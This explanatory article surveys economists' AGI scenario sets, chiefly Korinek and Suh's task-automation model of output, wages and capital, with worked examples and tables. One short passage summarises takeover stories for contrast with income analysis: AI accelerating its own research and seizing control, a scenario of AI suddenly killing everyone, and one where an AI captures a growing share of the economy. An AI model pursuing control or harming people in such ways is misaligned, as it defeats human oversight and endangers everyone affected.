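# Economists' scenario sets for the transition to artificial general intelligence

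## What is an economist's scenario set, and what do you need to know to read one?

A scenario set is a small group of worked-out futures for an economy. Economists make assumptions about a technology, such as how much work AI can do by a given year, and use a model to calculate what happens to output, wages and employment. They then repeat this with different assumptions. Since 2023 several economists have built such sets around artificial general intelligence (AGI). The best known is *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which defines AGI as AI able to perform all the tasks that humans can perform. The most detailed recent one is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which covers the US economy up to 2030. It comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that builds the AI model Claude, though the views are the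 economists' own.

Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and they are hard to compare because many rest on different frameworks. When economists run several scenarios through one model, readers can trace differences in the results to differences in the assumptions.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so it can later be checked against what did. For example, the Uruguayan weekly Búsqueda reported in *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA* on a recent Financial Times survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. In the survey, 54 percent said that many or nearly all G20 countries would see large economic benefits and productivity gains from AI over the next decade.

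A scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, so it can be sound even if it never comes true. Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. "These scenarios are not predetermined," their co-author Peter McCrory told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

Scenarios tend to lose some of their conditions when people cite them in public. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI models spread through the economy in the coming year. That number comes from the most extreme of the three 2026 scenarios, and Financial Express, in *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, reminded readers that it is not a prediction. Clark gave one condition,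 but the scenario has several: by 2030 AI can help with or take over half of the economy's tasks, people and firms use it for 60 percent of that work, it more than doubles productivity there, machines do nine-tenths of the AI work on their own, and no new tasks appear for people.

Even without probabilities, a scenario set isn't neutral, because someone has to choose the cases. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who commented on a draft of the 2026 model disagreed about that choice. Some thought the extreme case was a thought experiment rather than a scenario, while others thought the mildest case understated what the data already show.

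### The IMF article of December 2023

Anton Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), a short piece in the IMF's magazine, brought the approach to a wide policy audience. Korinek was then an economist at the University of Virginia and has since moved to Anthropic. He started from a disagreement among AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, had said in May 2023 that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, and other researchers doubted it. Economists advise investors who face uncertainty to hold a portfolio, and Korinek applied the same reasoning to policy, where a finance ministry shouldn't plan for only one future when experts disagree this much.

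He proposed three cases:

- **Traditional, business as usual.** AI automates some cognitive work, and the people it displaces move into new jobs that are on average more productive than their old ones.
- **Baseline, AGI in 20 years.** AI advances gradually until, at the end of the period, it can perform all human work tasks.
- **Aggressive, AGI in five years.** The same thing happens on a shorter timetable.

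The first case differs from the other two in its assumption about the human brain. If people can always move on to some harder task, automation never finishes. If there is a limit to how complex a task the brain can perform, machines may eventually reach it, and the remaining question is when.

Korinek took his results from an early version of the model he built with Donghyun Suh. Output grows much as it has in past decades in the business-as-usual case, and far faster in both AGI cases. Wages rise at first in all three, then plummet in the AGI cases as the economy nears full automation. He attributed both the boom in output and the fall in wages to more abundant machines replacing scarce labour, and concluded that it should be possible to compensate workers out of the gains.

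Unlike the 2026 paper, the article included a judgement of likelihood. Korinek gave each of the three cases a probability greater than 10 percent, while calling himself highly uncertain. These minimums leave up to 70 percent unassigned and don't show which case is most likely, but they do support his aim of having governments test their tax systems and safety nets against every case. He repeated the judgement in October 2024 in slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), with the fast case now at "3-5 years". Counted from the original article, the five-year case runs out at the end of 2028.

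Korinek called his charts an illustration of possibilities rather than a precise prediction. The model assumes an efficient economy in which workers earn a competitive wage. Regulation, slow-moving organisations or a shortage of chips could delay AGI's spread until long after AGI becomes technically possible, and a society might keep human priests, judges and lawmakers regardless of what machines can do.

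### A clinic, task by task

Nearly all these models treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse at a clinic, for example, takes blood, bathes patients, records vital signs, orders supplies and writes discharge instructions. In Anthropic's version of this example, AI can't bathe patients, helps the nurse draft the discharge instructions, and may take over the recording and ordering entirely. It also creates new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency. Economists say that AI *augments* a task when a person does it with AI's help, and *automates* it when AI does it alone.

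The task view goes back at least to Zeira (1998), *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, which studied inventions that save labour but require more capital (machines, buildings and, today, computers). Zeira found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. A charting machine that pays for itself where nurses' wages are high may not do so where wages are low, so a technology can exist for years without everybody using it. The spread of an available technology into actual use is called *diffusion*.

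How much the clinic gains from automating one task depends on how well that task can replace the others. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of two tasks when their relative price changes by one percent. Tasks are *complements* if the elasticity is below one, in which case the scarce tasks limit total output, and *substitutes* if it is above one.

Suppose the clinic's output Y depends equally on paperwork P and examinations E, each starting at 1. With an elasticity σ, the standard formula is

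Y = [½·P^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0.5 this reduces to Y = 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/E). Ten times as much paperwork then raises output from 1 to about 1.8, and unlimited paperwork raises it only to 2, because the number of examinations, the *bottleneck*, hasn't changed. At σ = 2, ten times the paperwork would raise output to about 4.3, and more paperwork would keep raising it without limit.

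Korinek and Suh generally assume an elasticity below one, and Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. That value comes originally from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. Other published estimates range from below one to above one, so the elasticity is uncertain, even though a great deal depends on it.

People can also be complements to AI or substitutes for it. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall outright for workers whom AI can replace, but rise faster than GDP for workers whose labour AI makes more useful.

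### Who gets the money, and where growth comes from

The *labour share* is the fraction of income that is paid for work. In the United States it is about 60 cents of each dollar, and the other 40 go to the owners of capital. Total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If the clinic's income rises from $100 to $130 while the labour share drops from 60 to 50 percent, the staff together earn $65 instead of $60.

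*Capital accumulation* is the growth of the stock of machines, buildings and computers through saving and investment. Growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP) is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and extra capital, each weighted by its share of income. If the clinic treats 5 percent more patients with 1 percent more staff hours and 2 percent more equipment, and the income shares are 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, its TFP has grown by 5 − 0.6×1 − 0.4×2 = 3.6 percent.

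These terms help explain why automation raises productivity and displaces workers at the same time. Say the clinic pays its record-keepers a total of $100,000 a year, and software can do the same work for $90,000. The clinic saves $10,000, which is the productivity gain, and the record-keepers lose $100,000. If the software cost only $20,000, the gain would be $80,000, but the record-keepers would still lose $100,000. Displacement depends on the task's whole wage bill, not on how much the software saves. Economists call the $90,000 case "so-so automation" because the software is good enough to replace people but saves too little to make anyone much richer.

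Several things can counteract this. Cheaper care may bring in more patients, who need examinations that people still perform. New tasks may also appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, which opposes the displacement effect of automation. Using US industry data, they concluded that employment had grown more slowly over three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. Korinek and colleagues summarise the paper's figures as showing that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the rate at which tasks were automated until 2017.

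Whether new tasks can keep protecting workers from automation depends partly on how finely one divides work into tasks. Korinek and Suh use very small units, close to basic functions of the brain. At that scale, they argue, invention only recombines old tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot was a new job in 2023, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before. If machines can perform each of those tasks, a new combination of them won't protect workers. This view differs from Acemoglu and Restrepo's, and the difference explains much of why the AGI scenarios look so much bleaker for wages than the historical record does.

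Capital accumulation matters because workers earn more when they have more machines to work with. In standard models, firms build machines until the return on them falls back to its usual level, so in the long run the productivity gains go to wages. In the first few years, machines are still scarce, so their owners keep part of the gain.

Full automation breaks this link. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains this by scarcity. In the farming age, land was the scarce input and most people lived at subsistence. Industry made labour the scarce input, and its average return rose about twenty-fold. Once machines can do everything a worker does, firms can manufacture substitutes for labour, and nobody will pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs. In this literature, *wage collapse* means that wages fall to what a unit of capital earns.

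### Takeover stories ask something else

A fast-takeover story is a narrative in which AI speeds up AI research, becomes far more capable than people within months or a few years, and takes control. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), is one example. These stories are about who is in control, whereas economists ask who earns what and usually assume that people own the machines and collect the income. You can't tell who is in control from output figures. For example, a scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts numbers on the expectation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that growth will look ordinary until AI suddenly kills everyone. World GDP follows a path adapted from Korinek and Suh's baseline until 2030 and drops to zero in 2031, so nobody could use GDP to tell this future from the baseline before 2031. *Redistributive Policies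 for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers both income and control in one case, where growth accelerates but an AI captures a rising share of the economy and people no longer enjoy the proceeds.

### The sets side by side

Single estimates and models serve as reference points for the ends of the range. Korinek and colleagues place their mildest case slightly above an estimate by Acemoglu (2025) and compare their extreme case with Davidson's model of an AI take-off (2023) and a model by Erdil and colleagues (2025). *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which reviews Korinek and Suh alongside later work by Restrepo, Jones and Davidson, calls the resulting output paths "radically assumption-sensitive". The fourth column of the table is therefore best read first.

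| Set | Date | Horizon | Assumptions that differ | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek | December 2023 | AGI in 5 years, in 20, or not in view | Whether and when AI can do all human work | Output, wages |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Full automation in 5 years, in 20, or never | Whether human tasks have a maximum complexity; how fast automation advances through them (four scenarios) | Output, wages |
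| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | February 2026 | 2025 to beyond 2045 | Whose account of AI growth the path follows (five scenarios) | GDP |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | To 2030 | AI's reach, diffusion, gain per task, automation or augmentation, new tasks, ease of changing occupation (three scenarios) | GDP, wages, labour share, unemployment |
| *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* | September 2026 | Long run | Whether human thinking stays essential to production; who receives the gains | Growth, income shares, inequality |

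## How does Korinek and Suh's model decide whether wages rise or fall?

In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage depends on the share of tasks machines can do and the amount of capital per worker. Automation raises that share and, once it has gone far enough, lowers wages, while saving adds capital and raises them. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and economists still compare newer work with it. For example, Korinek and colleagues list it among the benchmarks for the extreme scenario in their 2026 paper.

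### Tasks in order of complexity

The model starts by dividing all paid work into small tasks and ordering them from least to most complex. Korinek and Suh measure a task's complexity by the compute, or amount of calculation, a machine needs to perform it. At a clinic, recording a temperature would come early in the order, and working out a treatment for someone with four illnesses would come much later.

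The *automation index*, I, is the most complex task that machines can do at a given date. They can also do every simpler task. The index grows exponentially at a constant rate g, as in Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and the economy doesn't affect this rate.

Wages depend on the index only through Φ (phi), the share of tasks that lie below it, so they depend on how tasks are spread along the list. One possibility is that the list never ends and tasks get rarer towards the difficult end. Korinek and Suh describe this with a Pareto distribution, in which the share left to people is I^(−λ) if the simplest task has complexity 1. With λ = 1, doubling the index halves the tasks left to people. With λ = 0.1, halving them takes a thousandfold increase in the index, and economists say the distribution has a thick tail. Either way, machines take over a constant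 percentage of the remaining tasks each year, equal to λ times g.

The list of tasks may instead end, as it does in Korinek's two AGI cases. The index then passes the last task on some date, and Φ reaches 1.

### When labour is scarce

In the baseline model, all workers are alike, and so are all units of capital. Workers (L) can do any task, but capital (K) can do only the tasks below the index, where one unit of capital produces as much as one unit of labour. Markets are competitive, so the wage equals what one more worker would add to output.

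As long as people are scarce, firms use them only where machines can't go. They spread the capital evenly over the automated tasks and the workers evenly over the rest. Output is then

Y = A·[K^((σ−1)/σ)·Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ)·(1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where A is general productivity and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below one.

Each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital, and each human-only task gets L/(1−Φ) units of labour. While the first number is larger, a worker is harder to come by than a machine and earns more. The two are equal when

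K/L = Φ/(1−Φ).

Beyond this point, there are more workers than firms can usefully employ on human-only tasks, so firms put some of them on tasks that machines also do. A worker on those tasks produces exactly as much as one unit of capital and earns the same. Output simplifies to A(K + L), and the wage and the return on capital both equal A.

If machines can do 80 percent of tasks, labour is scarce only while there are more than 4 units of capital per worker. This threshold rises to 9 units at 90 percent and 99 units at 99 percent. It doesn't depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Strong complementarity between tasks makes human work very valuable while labour is scarce, but doesn't prolong the scarcity.

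For example, when A = 1, L = 1, K = 4 and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(Φ²/4 + (1−Φ)²), and the wage is w = Y²(1−Φ)².

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 55% | 3.6 | 2.62 | 0.24 | 73% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
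| 100% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

### Why the wage has a hump

In the top row, no tasks are automated, so the capital is idle and one worker covers every task. Automating the first tasks puts the idle capital to use and lets the worker concentrate on the rest. Output rises quickly, and nearly all of the gain goes to labour because labour is the scarce input. The wage peaks at 55 percent automation and then falls, although output keeps growing until 80 percent.

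Korinek and Suh split the change in the wage into two parts. The productivity effect is the gain from using plentiful capital instead of scarce labour for a task, and it shrinks as capital covers more tasks. The displacement effect is the loss from crowding displaced workers into fewer tasks, and it grows because each percentage point automated is a larger share of the tasks that remain when 20 percent are left than when 70 percent are. In the example, when machines can do 30 percent of tasks, one more percentage point raises the wage by about 4.9 percent through productivity and lowers it by 2.9 percent through displacement. At 60 percent, the figures are 4 percent and 5 percent. Just short of 80 percent, they are roughly 0 and 10 percent.

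The fall can be much more abrupt than this. In a second example, Korinek and Suh assume ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2. Wages then climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and lose about 85 percent of their value by the time machines can do 91 percent. No one in that economy could tell from the climb alone that the drop was coming, so a long period in which automation raises wages is poor evidence that it will keep raising them.

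### What saving can and can't do

Doubling the capital stock to 8 when machines can do 80 percent of tasks lifts the wage from 1 to about 2.8, above the earlier peak. With the larger stock, labour stays scarce until machines can do 89 percent of tasks.

Korinek and Suh illustrate this with a *factor price frontier*, a curve showing the combinations of wage and return on capital at which competitive firms break even. More capital moves the economy along the curve, towards higher wages and lower returns. More automation rotates the curve around the point where the wage and the return both equal A, and raises its far end, which is the wage people would earn if capital were unlimited. In the example, this maximum wage is 1/(1−Φ)², or 6.25 at 60 percent automation, 25 at 80 percent and 10,000 at 99 percent.

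Automation therefore raises the wage if the return on capital stays the same, but can lower it if the amount of capital stays the same. Much of the disagreement about automation and wages arises because people differ on which of these they hold fixed. Suppose investors kept adding capital until each unit earned 0.36, as in the 60 percent row of the table. At 80 percent automation, the wage would be 6.8, but the economy would need 17 units of capital per worker, compared with 4 at the start. At 90 percent, the wage would be 21, but the economy would need 69 units per worker. At 99 percent, it would need about 6,700.

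When machines can do 100 percent of tasks, the wage is 1, however much capital there is. Extra capital helps workers only by making the tasks that machines can't do relatively scarcer, and no such tasks are left. Korinek and Suh prove that this holds for any saving behaviour, so a society can't avoid the collapse in wages by investing more. It can, however, reserve some tasks for people by law or custom, which Korinek and Suh model in an extension.

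The difference between automating 99 and 100 percent of tasks is enormous here, but only because the elasticity is below one, which makes every task indispensable. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) relaxes this assumption. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand or become hugely expensive as the economy grows, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without limiting growth. He suggests that crafts, hospitality and judging may be supplementary. If the last one percent of human tasks is supplementary, keeping it for people preserves some jobs but needn't make wages grow.

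In the optimistic half of Korinek and Suh's results, wages rise as long as some tasks remain human, but this requires those tasks to be bottlenecks. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, instead construct an economy in which all work is supplementary and output can grow without limit if any single task does.

### The race

How much a society must save to keep wages from falling depends on how many tasks are already automated. In the worked example, if machines take over another ten percentage points of tasks each year and capital doesn't wear out, society must save 14 percent of output when 60 percent of tasks are automated, 32 percent at 70 percent, and about 50 percent near 80 percent.

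For the long run, Korinek and Suh take the endless list of tasks and compare two speeds. One is λg, the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. The other is the growth rate of capital, which settles at

(A − ρ − δ)/η

when nearly all tasks are automated. Here A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. The paper sets these at 0.5, 0.04, 0.1 and 2, so capital grows at 18 percent a year. Labour stays scarce only if capital grows faster than the remaining tasks disappear, which puts one threshold at 18 percent. The other is 1−σ times as high, or 9 percent.

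| Remaining tasks automated per year | Long-run wage growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Twice the automation rate: 2% a year if machines take 1% of remaining tasks | Settles above zero if the rate is below 9% |
| 9% to 18% | Twice the gap to 18%: 12% a year if machines take 12% | Tends to zero |
| Above 18% | None; the wage falls to the return on capital and stays there | Tends to zero |

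When less than 9 percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, capital is plentiful but lacks new uses, so faster automation speeds up wage growth. Between 9 and 18 percent, capital is the constraint, and faster automation slows wage growth. Above 18 percent, wages collapse, even though the list of tasks is endless and machines never automate all of it. Korinek likewise writes in his 2024 restatement that wages may decline if automation is too fast, even without full automation. At 9 percent a year, half of the remaining tasks are automated in under eight years, and at 18 percent, in under four.

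The table's entry for the labour share in the middle range departs from the paper. Korinek and Suh state that the share tends to one there, which contradicts their own growth rates. Output grows at 18 percent a year and wages grow more slowly, so the share has to tend to zero even as workers become steadily richer. This combination is odd but not unique to their model. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) attributes the same pattern to Ray and Mookherjee (2022) and discusses it alongside a related result of its own.

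The thresholds also depend on how much people save. The paper's parameters imply a long-run saving rate of 56 percent of output. If people saved 30 percent, capital would grow at 5 percent a year, and the thresholds would drop to 2.5 and 5 percent. When the model is extended to include a fixed resource such as minerals, labour always loses its scarcity in finite time, because the resource limits how far capital can grow.

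Wages grow fastest when automation proceeds at exactly 9 percent, so a government that cared only about wages would slow automation to that pace. Korinek and Suh calculate that the economy would then lose little output at first, but eventually almost all of its potential output.

Korinek and Suh also let workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Once automation has passed that level for a worker, he or she earns only what capital earns, while the remaining workers share the gains from being scarce. If neither the list of tasks nor the range of human skill has a limit, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, and the wages of nearly everyone else collapse.

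Korinek and Suh word their main result in two ways. In the CEPR version, they say that there is always enough work for people if the distribution of complexity has a sufficiently thick tail. In the NBER version, the condition is that automation proceeds "sufficiently slowly". The NBER wording is more exact, because only the product of λ and g matters, so a thick tail doesn't protect wages if the index grows fast enough. It doesn't reflect a later rethink, since the blog Marginal Revolution quoted the NBER abstract in March 2024, the month that Korinek's Darden School of Business page, *Anton Korinek*, gives for the working paper.

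### Can new tasks save wages?

Many economists would object first to the model's fixed list of tasks. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) sets out the usual alternative, which follows earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo. A new technology creates tasks that only people can do and makes an equal number of automatable tasks obsolete, so the human share rises while the total stays the same. If a tenth of all tasks were replaced this way in the worked example, the machines' share would fall from 80 to 70 percent and the wage would double.

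Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine old tasks, and this seems right for full automation. Restrepo helped develop the case for new tasks, but wages also stop growing in his own AGI model, where machines can do all work.

The answer is weaker before full automation. Even if no task is ever new, demand can shift towards products that use more of the tasks machines can't do yet. The model rules this out by fixing the weight of each task. Such a shift would raise wages in the same way that new tasks do, and the recombination argument gives no reason to expect that it won't happen, though it isn't guaranteed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites Autor and colleagues (2024), who found that new occupations arise unevenly and depend on whether inventions augment or automate labour.

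People may also do new tasks for only a short time before machines take them over. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn a task from data about it, and data on one task help with similar ones. Nobody has data on a task that has just appeared, so people start with an advantage. If new tasks keep coming quickly, similar tasks are also new and the advantage lasts. If they come slowly, machines can learn them almost at once from older, similar tasks, even if people have never done them. The paper raises this second race, between the creation of tasks and the spread of data, as a possibility for future work, not as a measured result.

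Wages can collapse while most jobs still need a person, so counting the remaining jobs won't show whether wages rise or fall. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* treats a job as fully automated only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do 80 percent of tasks, and core tasks are spread independently across jobs, they can fully automate only 11 percent of jobs with ten core tasks. In the worked example, the wage has already collapsed by the time machines can do 80 percent of tasks.

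### Is compute the right measure of difficulty?

Sorting tasks by the compute they require assumes that enough computing power is all a machine needs. *Data-Driven Automation* makes data the limit instead. Its model still reaches full automation eventually if tasks share any data at all, but many tasks can be left to people for a surprisingly long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sorts tasks by how hard they are to carry out and to measure, and multiplies compute by a stock of reusable knowledge to get the effective scale of automation. On that view, people might keep doing a task because it is hard to check whether a machine did it well.

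Most of Korinek and Suh's mathematics would still hold under a different measure of task difficulty, because the wage depends on Φ and capital per worker, regardless of why the next task is hard. But the index may no longer grow smoothly and exponentially, and the long-run results may then lose their constant speed of automation.

Thompson and colleagues give reasons to doubt that growth. Quality-adjusted prices of microprocessors fell by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. They also report that most of the improvement in language models between 2014 and 2023 came from larger investment in compute, although better algorithms contributed a great deal. If spending drives the index, automation and capital accumulation aren't independent. A society that saved less would have less capital to support wages, but it would also automate more slowly.

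### Are people and machines interchangeable one for one?

The model assumes that a unit of capital matches a unit of labour at every automated task. Machines can still be more productive than people, as long as their advantage is the same across those tasks. If they were twice as productive, for example, one could count each machine as two units of capital and keep the same equations. The assumption excludes cases where machines are far better than people at some automated tasks and only just able to do others.

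Restrepo gives each task its own compute requirement. If replacing an hour of a nurse's record-keeping takes 1 unit of compute and replacing an hour of bathing patients takes 10, then even after full automation the nurse does best by bathing patients, and earns the value of the 10 units saved. In Korinek and Suh's version, every task saves the same amount of capital, so the nurse gains nothing by choosing one task over another.

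This benefits workers, but it doesn't restore wage growth. Restrepo finds that wages level off at the value of the compute that workers save, while output keeps growing with the supply of compute, so the labour share still tends to zero. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that people can stay employed even if AI is more productive at every task, because who does what depends on relative prices. This principle, known as comparative advantage, protects employment more than it protects pay.

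Restrepo gives a reason to doubt that people and machines would each specialise, as trading countries do. The machines' part of the work would grow with compute, while the human part would stay the same size. If the human part held back the rest, firms would gain by using some of the growing compute there too.

Restrepo also proves that total wages in the long run are higher with AGI than in an economy with no AI, because otherwise workers would do better by withdrawing to a zone without machines. Korinek and Suh's model has a weaker version of this result, since the wage in the table is 1 at both zero and full automation. Thompson and colleagues object that the economy is already partly automated, so moving to full automation could still leave workers worse off. In the example, moving from 60 to 100 percent automation cuts the wage from 2.56 to 1.

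Whether wages fall during the transition also depends on what limits automation. In a July 2025 draft, Restrepo finds that total wages never fall during the transition if compute is the limit, because firms automate gradually as more compute becomes available. If AI capability is the limit and enough compute is already available, wages can drop suddenly whenever a new application works. Korinek and Suh consider a related case, in which a batch of tasks becomes automatable before anyone has built the specialised capital for it. Wages fall as firms build this capital, then recover once people have left those tasks and further investment makes labour scarcer relative to capital in the work that remains.

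Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and AI capability to limit the automation of others. They cite Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimate that for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

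## What worlds does the model produce, and how firm are the numbers?

Korinek and Suh simulate four worlds that differ only in how human tasks are distributed by complexity. Three of them appeared earlier in Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (2023). The fourth is a "bout of automation", in which wages collapse and later recover.

| World | What machines can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
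| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks more each year, without end | Grows about 2% a year | Rise nearly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise a little, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks after 5 years | Growth reaches 18% a year, sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large batch within a few years, then an endless tail | Takes off, then slows again | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

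All four worlds start from the same economy. Machines can do 61 percent of tasks, there are 4.6 units of capital per worker, and labour receives 66 percent of income. General productivity, A, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks are both 0.5. Korinek and Suh show the wage paths only in charts, but their formula gives a starting wage of about 1.40, output of 2.14 per worker, and a return of 0.16 a year on each unit of capital.

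With these settings, the economy starts slightly past the level of automation at which wages peak. Given 4.6 units of capital per worker, that peak comes when machines can do 58 percent of tasks and labour gets 71 percent of income. More automation therefore lowers wages from the start unless investment makes up for it.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share at which wages peak depends only on the amount of capital per worker. It then estimates that real economies have not yet reached that peak, so further automation would still raise average wages, though it could lower them in some sectors. If that estimate is right, wages in the AGI worlds would rise for longer before they fell. They would still end at the same level, because the last stretch of automation brings them down.

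### Four paths

In business as usual, A never changes, so automation has to represent all technical progress. The 2 percent growth rate is the assumed 1 percent automation rate divided by one minus the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.8, the same automation rate would produce 5 percent growth. The 2 percent is a long-run rate. At the paper's settings, output would grow by about 1.5 percent a year in the first decade and wages would grow more slowly, so the labour share would slip. After a century, people would still do 14 percent of tasks.

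In the baseline AGI world, machines take over about 2 percentage points of all tasks each year, and in the aggressive one about 8. If the capital stock never grew, labour would lose its scarcity when machines could do 82 percent of tasks. Machines would reach that share in 11 years at the baseline pace and 2.7 years at the aggressive pace. Investment postpones the date, but it has so little time to build up capital in the aggressive world that wages there collapse after about 3 years.

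The wage ends at 0.5 in both AGI worlds, 64 percent below its starting level. The return on a unit of capital roughly triples over the same period, from 0.16 to 0.5.

The bout of automation scenario combines a finite list of tasks with an endless one. AI quickly takes over a large batch, such as much of today's cognitive work. A tail of other tasks remains, because they are hard or because law and custom keep machines out. Wages collapse much as they do in the aggressive scenario. But people keep saving, and each new machine makes the remaining human work scarcer relative to capital.

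If 5 percent of tasks stay human, labour becomes scarce again at 19 units of capital per worker, about four times the starting stock. Capital growing at 18 percent a year reaches that level in about eight years. If only 1 percent of tasks stay human, the threshold is 99 units, and capital takes about 17 years to reach it. The recovery in year 9 therefore depends on the share of tasks that stay human, which Korinek and Suh don't list among their settings.

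In the first years of a wage collapse, a government couldn't tell from wages alone whether the collapse was temporary. Bridging loans and retraining might make sense if wages will recover within a decade, but not if machines are about to take over the remaining tasks.

### Where the 18 percent comes from

The growth rate in the AGI worlds is the long-run growth rate of capital from the previous section:

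(A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 0.18.

Once machines can do everything, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, however much capital there already is, so a machine produces its own cost in two years. Wear and tear (δ) uses up 0.1 of the 0.5, and people want 0.04 as compensation for waiting (ρ), which leaves 0.36. Because people prefer smooth consumption over time (η = 2), consumption grows at only half that rate, or 18% a year.

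None of these numbers is an estimate of what AGI would do. Korinek and Suh describe the values as standard in the literature, but the value of A has an unusually large effect in this model because it determines what capital earns when people are no longer needed. In many growth models, A only sets the units for measuring output.

Present-day data on income shares can't determine the value of A either. In the table below, every row starts with the same labour share (66 percent), the same return on capital (16 percent) and the same ratio of capital to output. Only A and the share of tasks that machines can already do differ, and the other columns follow from the paper's formulas.

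| A | Tasks machines can already do | Growth after full automation | Fall in the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | 3% a year | 12% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 8% a year | 35% |
| 0.5 (the paper's value) | 61% | 18% a year | 64% |
| 1.0 | 86% | 43% a year | 95% |

Choosing between the rows requires knowing what share of tasks machines can already do. Nobody has measured this for tasks as small as Korinek and Suh's, which are far smaller than those in O\*NET, the standard US occupational database. For example, teaching economics is one task in O\*NET but dozens in the model, from recalling a theory to reading the students' faces.

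The 18 percent also requires people to save 56 percent of output. In the simulations, one household receives all the income and does all the saving, so it doesn't matter whether income comes from wages or profits. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* separates savers by the source of their income and finds that rapid automation can reduce the savings that finance it. Wages fall and workers save less, possibly before machine owners save enough to pay for the next round of investment. That would delay the boom, although owners who save a large part of their profits could eventually finance it alone.

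### Why output soars while wages fall

The boom in output and the collapse in wages have the same cause. Once machines can do every task, human work no longer limits output, and employers no longer have to pay a wage of 1.40 for it.

From then on, output per worker is 0.5 × (K + 1), where K is capital per worker. With 10 units of capital, output is 5.5, more than twice its starting level, and the wage is 0.5, so the labour share is 9 percent. Thirteen years later, at 18 percent growth, capital is 100 units, output is about 50, and the labour share is 1 percent.

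The household in the simulations owns all the capital, so it gets richer throughout. A real household that lived only on its wage would lose 64 percent of its income. Korinek suggests giving such workers a small share of the additional output, but expects that politics could obstruct this. At 100 units of capital, less than 2 percent of output would bring every worker's income back to 1.40.

The transfer can fairly be called "a small slice" of output only in the later years. It would be much harder to make at the moment of collapse, when the economy has barely started to grow. In the aggressive world, output per worker is then only about 3.2, and the transfer would take 28 percent of it. With wages included, workers would receive 44 percent of output, which is all that remains if society also saves the 56 percent required for long-run growth. The owners of capital would have nothing left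 to consume unless investment slowed.

Abundance also wouldn't make everything cheap. Korinek points out that prices are relative to one another, so if computers, robots and human labour become cheaper, something else becomes more expensive. He suggests housing, energy and food, which are what people spend money on when their wages have collapsed.

### Land, minerals and other things nobody can make more of

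Firms can build more computers, robots and chip factories, even if it takes several years, but they can't make more land or minerals. To include such resources, Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor of production whose owners receive 10 percent of income.

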